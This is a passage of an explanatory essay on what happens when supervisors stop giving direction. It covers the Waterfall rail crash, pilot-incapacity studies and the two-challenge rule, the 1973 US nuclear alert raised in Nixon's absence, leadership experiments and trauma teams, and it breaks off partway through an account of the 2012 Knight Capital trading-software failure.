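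It is unclear how much this affected Van Kessel. If he didn't realise the train was out of control until the last moment, he had little chance to feel intimidated. The evidence for an authority gradient comes partly from informal conversations with other guards. The gradient better explains why the railway was wrong to rely on guards in general than what this guard did. Fatigue may have mattered more. He was on the fifth of nine early shifts, and the railway's model put his fatigue at more than twice that of an average working week, though still within its limit. His lawyers suggested that he had fallen into a microsleep, but he denied having slept.

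*Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report* (McInerney, 2005) lists five causes carried over from McInerney's first report: emergency training, teamwork between drivers and guards, tiring rosters, poor medical checks, and the failure to deal with the known weakness in the pedal.

### Nobody took charge after the crash

Direction then lapsed at the railway's control centre too. Guards had no access to the train radio, so Van Kessel reported the accident in a series of mobile phone calls that kept breaking up. The signaller at Waterfall had seen a warning on his track display but took it for an equipment fault. He couldn't radio the train because it was in another signal box's area, so he had to phone that box and ask its staff to call the train.

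By 7.18am staff in the control centre knew that the power was off, the track was showing a fault, and the driver was not answering. Six people there became involved, but the procedures were unclear and nobody took the lead. Staff who managed the electricity supply followed their normal routine for a power cut and tried to restore current to the fallen overhead wires while passengers were climbing out of the wreckage.

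McInerney recommended naming one member of the control centre's staff as emergency coordinator and training guards to use the radio. Both recommendations had been carried out, according to the national rail safety regulator's progress report, *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (ONRSR, 2018).

### Pilots who pretended to collapse

The guard was far from the driver and had no training in spotting a collapse. Three decades earlier, airlines had tested how a better-placed colleague would respond. In 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen published a study of simulated incapacity among pilots at a major American airline. An earlier round had dealt with obvious collapse, but this one dealt with subtle incapacity, in which a pilot stays upright in the seat but stops doing the job.

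Captains in a flight simulator pretended to become incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility. The second pilot, called the first officer, was qualified to fly the aircraft and sat beside the captain with a full set of controls and instruments. In about a quarter of the flights, the first officer did not take over and the aircraft hit the ground.

That result makes it hard to blame the Waterfall crash on one guard's poor performance. The first officers had almost every advantage over him, and many still failed. But a count of crashes doesn't distinguish first officers who noticed nothing from those who noticed and held back, and the two problems need different remedies. In a simulator, a first officer may also be more alert than on a real flight because he expects a test, or slower to act because he thinks the captain is part of it.

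### Two unanswered calls

Airlines deal with this through the two-challenge rule. If the pilot flying does something wrong or fails to do something necessary, the other pilot challenges them. If two challenges get no proper response, the other pilot assumes that the first is incapacitated and takes control.

This is a succession rule, which sets in advance who takes over and what triggers it. It mainly reduces hesitation. Without it, a first officer whose captain has gone quiet might wonder whether the captain is concentrating, annoyed or ill while the aircraft keeps descending. With it, the first officer can take over after the captain fails to answer twice, without having to work out why. The rule also makes taking over less of an insult, since a captain who was only distracted can see that his colleague followed a procedure. He can then have the controls back, so a false alarm usually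 does little harm.

The rule does less to get someone to make the first challenge. Airlines partly solve this with routine calls, such as those at set heights on the approach, which the other pilot must answer even when all is well. A captain who answers "correcting" and then does nothing can also defeat a simple version of the rule, so it has to require a proper response, not just any reply.

Under a two-challenge rule, the guard at Waterfall could have rung the bell twice, waited five seconds each time, and then braked. If he had started when the train passed 90km/h, he would probably have had time to slow it by the few kilometres an hour needed to prevent the derailment. But by his own account he noticed the problem much later, and nothing in his cab warned him of excessive speed. The rule would also have needed a speed alarm or a routine call to the driver after each station.

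### A device that asks for an answer

Anderson had recommended a device called a vigilance control. It waits for a set period, shows the driver a light, then sounds a warning, and applies the brakes if the driver still has not responded. Some cars and drones also use this kind of time-out, in which a default action takes effect after a fixed waiting period. In modern vigilance controls, the waiting period depends on the train's speed, and ordinary driving actions count as responses, so a busy driver gets fewer prompts.

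A pedal only has to be held in position, and an unconscious driver's body can do that. A vigilance control requires the driver to act at a particular moment, so a limp leg or a wedged flag cannot satisfy it. It is slower to respond, though, because it has to run through its cycle before it brakes, while a working pedal reacts as soon as the pressure is released.

At Waterfall, the delay on a modern vigilance control would have been just short enough. Only the modern type could complete its cycle in less than 60 seconds, and the train had about 68 seconds. A study for the Commission concluded that a device like the one already fitted to the state's double-deck intercity trains would have braked in time to keep the train upright. With an older type, the train could have run at maximum power for a full minute after the driver's last action. The NSW Ministry of Transport warned against treating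 vigilance controls as a complete substitute for the pedal, because on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than even the shortest cycle.

A driver's response is also weak evidence of attention. A drowsy driver may learn to press a button whenever a light comes on without thinking about the track ahead, much as users of AI agents come to approve requests without reading them. In its report on another accident, the ATSB, Australia's federal transport investigator, suggested that vigilance controls might work less well on busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers already have a lot to do.

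McInerney recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacity. The state government replied that all its passenger trains except one small fleet already met this standard, listing pedals, vigilance controls and trainstops as the defences. On that fleet, the guard would ride in the front with the driver until new trains arrived, where he could see if the driver collapsed.

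The trainstops on the government's list would not have helped at Waterfall. A trainstop is a trackside device that brakes a train if it passes a red signal, and every signal ahead of Zeides was clear. Of the pedal and the trainstops, only the pedal could have stopped the train.

McInerney also recommended automatic train protection, which compares a train's speed with the limit and brakes if the train is going too fast. It works whether or not the driver is conscious, so it would also brake if an awake driver went too fast by mistake. The government said that the version he recommended would require replacing all the trackside signals on the network, and asked for a further review. The regulator later accepted an alternative design. In 2018 ONRSR still listed the recommendation as open, with a target date of 31 May 2021, more than 18 years after the accident.

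## October 1973: a US nuclear alert decided in the president's absence

Unlike the guard at Waterfall and the managers of the platforms near Piper Alpha, who did too little when direction stopped, a group of American officials took major action on the night of 24 October 1973. While President Richard Nixon was in the White House residence, probably asleep, they put US forces around the world on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and drafted a warning to the Soviet leader in Nixon's name.

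Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. The Soviet Union armed the Arab side and the US armed Israel. On 22 October the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire that the two powers had negotiated. Israeli troops kept advancing and threatened to cut off Egypt's Third Army, a force of about 20,000. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, asked both powers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire.

Nixon was fighting to stay in office. His vice-president, Spiro Agnew, had resigned on 10 October. Ten days later Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired, and members of Congress increasingly called for Nixon's impeachment.

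### Two phone calls about waking the president

*The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, draws on transcripts of that night's phone calls, notes by the country's most senior military officer, and the participants' memoirs.

Soon after 7pm, Nixon phoned Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state and national security adviser. Kissinger later wrote that he had never heard Nixon so agitated. Nixon said his enemies wanted to kill him and that he might physically die. The call interrupted Kissinger's conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who had just told him that Moscow would support sending Soviet and American troops. Kissinger didn't mention this to Nixon.

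At 9.35pm Dobrynin rang again and read out a letter to Nixon from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops together. If the US refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

Kissinger then asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether he should wake the president, and Haig said no. They spoke again at 10.20pm. Kissinger said Nixon "would just start charging around" if they told him before they had analysed the problem. Haig replied that Nixon had to be part of everything Kissinger was doing, but when Kissinger asked again about waking him, Haig ignored the question. Haig asked him to move the meeting from the State Department to the White House, where Kissinger would be acting as the president's adviser and could more plausibly claim the president's authority.

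### From the letter to the alert

The meeting began at about 10.40pm in the White House Situation Room. Seven officials attended, none of whom held elected office: Kissinger, who led it; James Schlesinger, the defence secretary; Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; William Colby, director of the CIA; Haig; and two of Kissinger's staff, Brent Scowcroft and Jonathan Howe.

Moorer thought Moscow might have planned the threat. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of weapons to the region had suddenly stopped, which could mean the planes were about to carry troops. Kissinger suggested that if Soviet troops could get in, the US should consider telling Israel to attack the Third Army. Moorer warned that this would give the Soviets a justification for intervening.

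They decided to raise the alert. The DEFCON (defence readiness condition) scale runs from 5, the calmest level, to 1, which signals that nuclear war is imminent. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, DEFCON 3 put nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert, while DEFCON 2 would have meant that nuclear forces were ready for imminent use. Moorer sent the order for DEFCON 3 at 11.41pm, under Schlesinger's direction. Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft, and crews at the nuclear missile silos stepped up their preparations. Just after midnight the group also ordered aircraft carriers towards the fighting, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division.

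The officials who ordered the alert combined it with diplomacy. According to a note in *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, the State Department's published record, a message went to Sadat in Nixon's name at 11.55pm. Kissinger wanted it to persuade Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops. The reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy at 5.40am. It rejected a joint force and warned of "incalculable consequences" if the Soviets acted alone, but offered to add some non-combat American and Soviet staff to the UN's observers. Nixon hadn't seen the reply. Kissinger briefed him at 8am, and he approved what the officials had done.

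### Did Nixon approve the alert beforehand?

The people involved gave incompatible accounts, and some changed their own.

| Whose account | When | Nixon's part that night |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Haig, on the phone | 24 October 1973 | Kissinger has not spoken to him about the letter, and Haig does not want to wake him. |
| Schlesinger, to reporters | 26 October 1973 | He was "in complete command at all times". |
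| Nixon, to reporters | 26 October 1973 | He ordered the alert himself, shortly after midnight. |
| Nixon's memoirs | 1978 | He told Haig to meet Kissinger at the White House and plan a firm reaction, and thought even an alert might be necessary. |
| Kissinger's memoirs | 1982 | Haig thought him too distraught to take part, and Kissinger agreed. |
| Haig's memoirs | 1992 | Haig told him about the crisis, and he replied with a wave of the hand, "you handle the meeting". |
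| Schlesinger, in an interview | 2007 | Haig went back and forth, reporting what he had and had not agreed to. |

The Nixon Foundation (2014) relies on Nixon's memoirs and credits him with raising the alert. The phone transcripts, the only account in the table from before the order, are evidence against this. Nixon's and Haig's memoirs are also hard to reconcile. Nixon wrote that he proposed a meeting at the White House when Haig told him about the letter. But by the official history's reading, Haig placed his talk with Nixon after the 10.20pm call, in which Haig and Kissinger had already agreed to meet at the White House.

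The transcripts don't rule out that Haig went to see Nixon in the 20 minutes before the meeting. The official historians are sceptical, and suggest that if Haig did keep leaving the room, he may have been pretending to consult Nixon, or that Schlesinger misremembered the meeting in a way that preserved the fiction of presidential authority. Burr concludes that Nixon played no part in the evening's policy discussions.

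It is less clear why Nixon played no part. The historian Jussi Hanhimäki wrote that Nixon had been drinking and was in no condition to make informed decisions. Robert Dallek, another historian, only asked whether Nixon was on sedatives. The transcripts are evidence of what two subordinates thought of his state, but neither had gone to check on him.

Even if Haig's version is true, it describes a poor sort of delegation. He admitted that Nixon had not specifically ordered an alert, but claimed that they all knew he wanted one. They had reason to be less sure, because Burr's documents show that during Kissinger's trip to Moscow a few days earlier, Nixon had told him to arrange for the US and the Soviet Union to enforce a peace settlement jointly. Kissinger was shocked and refused. Brezhnev was now proposing a joint force to police a ceasefire, which was different but close enough that Nixon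 might have wanted to discuss it.

Kissinger had also withheld information from Nixon earlier in the war. On the first day, he waited two and a half hours before telling Nixon that fighting was about to start, and he urged Haig to keep the president in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves". According to Haaretz (2019), Nixon's domestic troubles left Kissinger to manage many of the war's crises on his own. Yet Nixon could still give clear direction. In mid-October, when Kissinger wanted to end the US military airlift of weapons to Israel after a day or so, Nixon insisted on a full airlift.

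It is therefore unclear whether Nixon withdrew or his subordinates shut him out. The airlines' rule calls for two challenges, but judging by the transcripts, nobody challenged Nixon.

One argument for letting Nixon sleep was that, if he was drunk or in despair, he might have responded to the nuclear crisis with a reckless order that his officials would have had to obey or defy. But he could give such an order whether or not they woke him, so the same risk was also a reason to find out what state he was in.

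### What the officials had the authority to do

The defence secretary is second to the president in the military chain of command and shares control of the DEFCON level with him. Schlesinger's order was therefore probably lawful even if Nixon knew nothing about it.

Kissinger had no power to command troops as secretary of state, and as national security adviser he could only advise. The group as a whole could not give orders either. The White House called the gathering a meeting of the National Security Council, which by law exists to advise the president. Kissinger preferred to call it a meeting of the Washington Special Actions Group, a committee for handling crises. A State Department intelligence chief later called it a "curious little rump NSC meeting".

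Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, and the group did not come close to doing that. But the letter to Brezhnev, sent in Nixon's name, also needed his authority. Staff often draft presidents' letters, but this one threatened a nuclear power, and Nixon had not read it. If Soviet troops had landed in Egypt and fought Americans there, someone would have had to wake him and ask for decisions about a crisis that others had been running for hours.

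No formal transfer of power was possible that night because there was no vice-president. Nixon had nominated Gerald Ford to replace Agnew, but Congress hadn't yet confirmed him. The 25th Amendment to the US constitution, in force since 1967, lets a president temporarily hand his powers to the vice-president. It also lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve.

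The next in line was the Speaker of the House, whom the Office of the Historian's *Persons* lists as Carl Albert, a Democrat from Oklahoma. Under the succession law of 1947, Albert would have had to resign from Congress to act as president, and the law did not specify who could declare a living president unable to serve. Even if the cabinet had been willing to act, it would have been handing the presidency to the opposition party during an impeachment fight. These rules were written for death or serious illness and did not suit a president who might recover by morning.

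### The case for the officials, and against them

Within two hours of Dobrynin reading out the letter, the group discussed Soviet motives, considered the military options and issued the order. The military and intelligence chiefs were in the room, and Moorer objected to Kissinger's most dangerous suggestion. The next day Sadat dropped his request for Soviet troops, and the Security Council passed a new ceasefire resolution that set up a UN force. No Soviet troops went to fight in Egypt. Kissinger later praised his colleagues for carrying the country through a "crisis of authority".

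The group may also have had a stronger reason to act than the public knew. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA briefings traced the alert to intelligence that the Soviet Union was delivering nuclear weapons to Egypt. But in the official history, the warning signs Moorer raised at the meeting all concern conventional forces.

Kissinger was badly placed to lead the discussion because he had helped cause the crisis. On 22 October he had told Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, that Washington wouldn't protest violently if her forces kept moving while he was flying home. Schlesinger did not know this. At the meeting Kissinger speculated about hardliners in the Kremlin and asked, "What did we do wrong?", though he knew that what he had told Meir was part of the answer. Nobody senior to Kissinger was there to question him, though Nixon might not have drawn this out of him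 either.

The group also misjudged how public the alert would be. Kissinger wanted only the Soviets to notice, and Moorer said it could be done discreetly. Schlesinger was amazed at this, since the military would be phoning reservists at home to call them in. Kissinger later heard about the alert on the radio. Apart from Britain, the NATO allies learned of the alert more than seven hours after it began.

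### How Moscow read the alert

Brezhnev had been bluffing. Burr, citing the recollections of Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official involved at the time, says that Brezhnev himself added the sentence about acting alone, hoping to push the Americans into restraining Israel. Nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, intended a military move or expected a military response. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, likewise attributes the Soviet conduct to bad crisis management rather than a plan to undermine American influence.

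This weakens the claim that the alert worked, since there was apparently no invasion to prevent. The alert may still have made Brezhnev more careful. On 25 October he replied without repeating his threat and said he had sent 70 observers, which Kissinger took as conciliatory. But the letter in Nixon's name and Sadat's change of mind could have produced the same reply.

Schlesinger later said the alert was meant to show that Washington could still react. Brezhnev seems to have taken it differently. The Soviet leaders understood little about Watergate, and he wondered whether Nixon's nerves were more strained than they had thought. Some of his colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces, but he refused, saying, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first". Brezhnev was attributing the alert to Nixon, who, as far as the transcripts show, had not been involved in the decision.

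Brezhnev's restraint does not excuse the decision in Washington, because the officials could not have known that he would overrule his colleagues. If he had mobilised, they would have had to decide in the early hours whether to go to DEFCON 2. It would be unfair, though, to blame them for taking him seriously, since they could not have known that he was bluffing.

### Who was responsible?

Even if every decision that night was sound, it was hard to say who should be held accountable for them. Schlesinger had given the order, but he told reporters that the president had been in command. Nixon said that he had given the order himself, though he had apparently slept through it. If the alert had led to war, Congress would have been questioning Nixon about a decision he hadn't made, while the officials who had made it said it was his.

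Nixon's approval at 8am did little to fix this. The alert was already eight hours old, and although he could still have ended it, the letter could not be taken back. He also did not regain control once he was awake. That afternoon Schlesinger asked Kissinger, not Nixon, whether to lower the alert, and Kissinger told him to keep it until midnight.

Separating the decision from the responsibility for it also caused trouble abroad. Schlesinger and Kissinger had avoided mentioning Brezhnev's letter in public so that he could back down quietly. At a press conference on 26 October, Nixon confirmed that the letter existed, compared the crisis to the Cuban missile crisis and cited his handling of it as a reason to stay in office. Kissinger was furious and asked Haig to smooth things over. In *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, Dobrynin (1973) noted that Haig called right after the press conference,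 worried about the impression Nixon had made. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes an angry conversation between the two men that day.

The Nixon Library (2023) still says Nixon raised the alert, while the National Security Archive attributes the order to Schlesinger and Kissinger. Moorer wrote up the meeting soon afterward, but the State Department did not publish his notes until 2011, after Nixon, Haig and Moorer had died.

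## Experiments with human teams whose leaders give little direction

Accidents are poor evidence of what usually happens when a supervisor stops directing. We know how Piper Alpha's manager behaved because 167 men died and a public inquiry followed. There would have been no such inquiry if a manager had frozen during a small gas leak and his crew had closed the valve without him. To learn whether groups generally do worse without direction, researchers have to choose the groups before they know how things will turn out. Some have surveyed employees about their bosses, and others have put teams in a laboratory under different kinds of leader.

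### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure laissez-faire leadership by asking subordinates. In the standard survey, the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, subordinates rate how often their leader avoids decisions, is missing when needed or is slow to answer urgent questions. Buch, Martinsen and Kuvaas (2015) describe laissez-faire leadership as a failure to meet subordinates' legitimate expectations, and therefore as more than a lack of leadership.

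Those expectations should distinguish neglect from trust, but they differ from person to person. Suppose a ward manager visits two nurses equally rarely. The experienced nurse wants no help and reports that the manager is there when needed, while the new nurse reports that the manager is absent. A manager can therefore get a low score despite neglect that has not yet mattered, or a high score because a subordinate wanted more attention than a trusting manager thought necessary.

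In 2007 the psychologist Anders Skogstad and colleagues published a survey of 2,273 employees in Norway, who described their leader and their working conditions. According to Buch and colleagues, laissez-faire leadership was associated with role ambiguity (not knowing what the job requires), role conflict (facing incompatible demands), quarrels with co-workers, and bullying. In *Relationships between stressful work environments and bullying*, Hauge, Skogstad and Einarsen (2007) also found a strong link between laissez-faire leadership and bullying in a representative sample of 2,539 Norwegian workers.

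A survey taken at one time can't show what came first, so it can't establish that neglect caused all this. Neglect plausibly could, because if the boss never settles who does what, people argue about it, and nobody stops the argument from turning nasty. But employees may also call their boss absent because the boss failed to stop the bullying, or a manager may have withdrawn from a department that was already quarrelling. An unhappy employee may also give negative answers to every question.

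Surveys that question the same people more than once give better evidence, though their results conflict. Nielsen, Skogstad and colleagues surveyed 1,149 Norwegian employees twice, six months apart. Laissez-faire leadership did not predict later anxiety, but anxiety in the first survey did predict how people rated their leader in the second. But Skogstad, Aasland and colleagues found in *The relative effects of constructive, laissez-faire, and tyrannical leadership* that dissatisfied employees did not later report more destructive leadership, which counts against the idea that unhappiness leads people to rate their bosses worse.

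Ågotnes, Nielsen and colleagues surveyed 1,164 Norwegian workers three times over a year. They found that unclear roles were linked to bullying through conflicting demands, and that the link was stronger under laissez-faire leaders. This suggests that a leader's neglect does the most damage when subordinates already have a problem only the leader can settle. A crisis creates many such problems at once, but these surveys covered months of ordinary work and did not measure how well anyone handled an emergency.

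### Seventy-two teams and a chemical fire

In *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (2022), Post, De Smet and colleagues gave 216 students a simulated emergency. Two-thirds came from a Belgian military academy and the rest from a Dutch university. They worked in teams of three, with a fire commander in charge of a police officer and a chemical specialist. Each member knew things the others didn't, such as which chemicals could spread the fire or which buildings might collapse. Each team had up to ten minutes to decide where to send its units, which roads to close and whom to evacuate.

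The researchers randomly assigned half the teams to directive leadership, in which the commander gives instructions and expects compliance. The other half had participative leadership, in which the commander asks for ideas and encourages people to share what they know. In each team, the member who felt most comfortable with the assigned style became the leader and had a short training session in it.

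Every team faced two familiar emergencies, which resembled its training, and two unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar ones, for example, a resource the team had relied on was missing, or there were too many fires to put out. The researchers scored accuracy by comparing the cost of a team's decisions with the lowest possible cost. The differences below are estimates from their statistical model.

| Emergency | Accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Time to decide |
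|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Directive teams about 14 points higher | Directive teams about 80 seconds faster |
| Unfamiliar | Participative teams about 10 points higher | Directive teams about 27 seconds faster, which could be chance |

In a familiar emergency the team had a routine, and they carried it out sooner and better when the commander gave orders. When the routine no longer fitted, the commander needed what the other two knew. The ten-minute limit may have hidden some of the delay caused by asking them, though. Teams used the full ten minutes in 31% of the unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 4% of the familiar ones, and some might have talked for much longer without the limit.

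Participative leaders still gave direction. Their team members rated them 3.55 out of 5 for directive behaviour, not far below the 3.97 that directive leaders received. They asked questions, but they also took charge and recorded the final decision. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a commander should direct a team, not evidence that teams do well in unfamiliar crises when the commander says nothing.

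Team members rated both kinds of leader almost equally participative, but trained observers who watched recordings without knowing which style they were seeing did find a difference. If people can't reliably report how their leader behaved a few minutes ago, survey answers about a boss's behaviour over several months may be unreliable too.

### A walkout, and a leader who did little

*When inspiration does not fit the bill* (Wegge, Jungbauer and Shemla, 2019) describes an experiment that comes closer to a supervisor withdrawing direction. In it, 88 people took part in a brainstorming competition. Some went through a staged crisis in which a member of their group made a show of walking out, and the rest were a control group. Afterwards, half the participants had a charismatic leader, one who tries to inspire people, and half had a laissez-faire leader.

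In the crisis, people generally performed better under the charismatic leader, but charismatic leadership lowered the performance of those who most valued directing themselves. Some people seem to work better when a leader leaves them alone, even just after a shock.

The experiment split 88 people across four conditions, or about 22 in each, and the personality groups within each condition were smaller still, so the exception needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The crisis was also mild. A person who resents a pep talk while thinking up ideas might welcome a plain instruction during a fire, and the experiment didn't include a leader who simply gave instructions.

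### Directed teams start faster and learn less

The best style may also depend on how long a team has worked together. Lorinkova, Pearsall and Sims, in *Examining the Differential Longitudinal Performance of Directive versus Empowering Leadership in Teams*, followed 60 teams of five students through ten rounds of a military simulation. Four members placed scouts, aircraft and other resources on a map to find and attack hidden targets, and the leader could then change their choices. Half the teams had directive leaders, and the rest had empowering leaders, who passed more decisions to the team and encouraged members to work out plans together.

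Each type of scout reported accurately from only one part of the map, and teams had to work out which part by comparing results. Teams lost points when the enemy destroyed their resources, so scores could be negative. Over the first five rounds, directed teams averaged about 7 points and empowered teams about minus 4. Empowered teams improved faster in the later rounds. They got better at placing scouts and at sending fuel to aircraft that needed it, and their members had more similar ideas of who did what.

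The empowered teams seem to have caught up with the directed ones. Lorinkova and colleagues write that the empowered teams eventually overtook the directed teams, but they also report no significant difference between the two groups at the end. The simulation stopped after ten rounds, so nobody knows whether the empowered teams would have pulled ahead.

For an organisation worried about losing a supervisor, the reason they caught up matters more than the final score. A directive leader coordinates the team personally, so members have little need to learn each other's jobs. This works well while the leader is there. If the leader collapses, the team loses both its orders and its only means of coordinating its work. No leader in the experiment disappeared, so this is an inference, but it suggests that the teams with the best early results may be the most vulnerable to losing their leader.

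Lorinkova and colleagues nevertheless recommend directive leadership for emergency teams, which need to perform well from the start. They also warn managers against starting with orders and handing over control later, because a directed team may not have developed the habits it needs to run itself. An emergency service could avoid some of the conflict between these two pieces of advice by letting teams learn together in exercises, where a poor early score does no harm.

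### Surgeons who step back

Hospital trauma teams have to perform well immediately while also training their replacements. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied how teams do this at a large American trauma centre, which Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, identifies as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The researchers interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients.

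Three doctors could lead a team. The attending surgeon was the most senior, followed by the fellow, who had finished specialist training and was spending an extra year at the centre, and then a resident, who was still in training and often stayed for only a month or two. Only one of them led at a time, often not the most senior person in the room.

In one case, the victim of a car accident arrived by helicopter. The attending strolled in a few minutes later, said nothing, and slouched in a chair about eight feet from the bed with a soda and some notes. When the patient moaned in pain, the attending got up, questioned the fellow, ordered specific tests and procedures, and went back to his chair. Within minutes, leadership had passed from the fellow to the attending and back.

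Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation. One fellow said that residents got "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". The man in the chair might have scored as laissez-faire on a questionnaire, but he was close enough to hear the patient and had the skill to correct a mistake.

Senior doctors stepped back when a case was routine and took over when it was urgent or unusual. They also considered how much they trusted the junior doctor and whether they could correct the junior's errors. Some liked control more than others. One attending said that when two patients arrived together, he had to decide whether he could trust the fellow alone with one of them for the next ten minutes.

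Much of the direction also came from elsewhere, so the attending could stay silent without leaving the resident alone with the problem. A standard protocol set out the first steps of treatment, and experienced nurses watched the residents and either corrected them or fetched the attending. A resident who resented being pushed aside knew that the senior doctor was protecting the patient and that the rotation would soon end.

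The trauma centre seems to contradict the fire experiment. Senior doctors took over when a problem was unfamiliar, whereas the student commanders did better when they consulted their teammates. The results probably differ because the attending in Baltimore usually knew the most about an unusual injury, while the commander in the experiment knew no more than either teammate. A commander who gave orders without asking them therefore ignored two-thirds of the team's expertise.

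The trauma study is weaker evidence that dynamic delegation saves lives. The researchers saw few conflicts and errors, but they did not compare patients' outcomes with those at a hospital that worked differently. They also asked staff whether their early conclusions were right, which may have encouraged polite agreement.

An attending told the researchers that a senior doctor could always take over from a junior one, but never the reverse. Under that rule, a fellow has no clear way to replace an attending who freezes. Airlines have a two-challenge rule for that situation.

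### When silence is safe

The most important difference between the surgeon in the chair and the supervisors in the earlier cases seems to be that the surgeon could return. Herman Zeides could not return at all, and Nixon could not unless his staff woke him. A leader who plans to stay silent needs to be watching, or to have someone nearby who will fetch them, as the nurses did.

Skill also matters, including the ability to notice when someone else is in trouble. The guard at Waterfall had no training in this. Familiarity helps because a procedure can then replace the leader's direction, as the treatment protocol did. But Post and colleagues warn that people tend to think a crisis is more familiar than it is. The stay-put advice at Grenfell Tower, for example, suited only a familiar kind of fire.

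There is less evidence that shared goals help, because none of these experiments gave leaders and subordinates different aims. In the trauma unit everyone wanted the patient to live, so a resident could usually guess what the attending would want. The officials who acted for Nixon in 1973 had less reason to be confident that they could guess what he would want.

Laboratory experiments with random assignment can show that the leader's style caused a difference, which accident inquiries seldom can, but they are a poor guide to how large that difference would be in a real emergency. The participants were mostly students who had just met their leader, the leaders had at most half an hour's training in their style, and nobody could get hurt. A frightened crew with years of experience might depend on its leader much more or much less.

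The bigger problem is that hardly anyone has tested what happens when a leader who has been giving direction stops. The closest test is still the simulator study in which airline captains directed the flight and then, without warning, pretended to collapse. Researchers could do the same with the military simulation by having the leader go silent after round five. If directed teams depend on their leader for coordination, their scores should fall further than those of the empowered teams.

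## Knight Capital, 2012: faulty trading software and no procedure for stopping it

A program that loses direction carries on at full speed, whereas a person might slow down or ask a colleague what to do. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made trades that no customer had ordered, which cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Managers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but the program stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause.

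Most of the reliable detail comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique on a web engineering blog, warns against reading the order as an explanation of the accident, because the agency's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules. The order describes in detail the controls Knight lacked but includes little about who did what that morning.

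### How old code came back into use

The program was an order router called SMARS. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 each. It had to count the shares it had bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

An old router function called Power Peg used such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

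In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check. An order flagged "yes" now went through the new code on seven servers and started Power Peg on the eighth.

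When those orders arrived, the eighth server repeatedly sent out small orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

### Ninety-seven emails

The first signs were automatic emails that one of Knight's systems began sending at about 8.01am, before the market opened. They mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". By 9.30am the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and, according to the SEC, staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

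Kitchen Soap asks whether staff had received such emails before and had any reason to trust them, questions the SEC does not answer. Even someone who read the emails might not have recognized a problem, because Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier and a message that it was disabled could have looked like good news.

The SEC thinks a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring these emails, could have prevented the loss. Both are plausible. Staff had almost an hour and a half before trading opened, probably long enough to compare eight servers if someone had known to look.

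### From the opening bell to the stop

The SEC gives the times of only a few of the events that followed. Newspaper reporters Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced add other times, taken from an analysis of the exchange's trading volume. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, about the exchange's calls to Knight.

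| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30am | The market opens, and senior Knight staff see large positions building up in one account. | SEC |
| 9.33am | Trading on the exchange is more than double its recent average. | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 9.35am | Exchange officials ring Knight, and have to ring several times in all. | Slashdot |
| 9.58am | Trading volume peaks at about six times its recent average, then falls sharply. | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
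| About 10.15am | The 45 minutes of faulty trading end. | SEC |
| Unknown | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that have it, which makes the problem worse. | SEC |

It is unclear who stopped the orders. An article quoted on Slashdot says the exchange decided to shut Knight off after repeated calls. The SEC says only that Knight stopped sending the orders, without naming anyone or giving the exact time.

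Senior staff were watching an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each one came from. Their main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave no alerts. It also didn't display the limits, so anyone watching it had to remember a limit to know that Knight had passed it.

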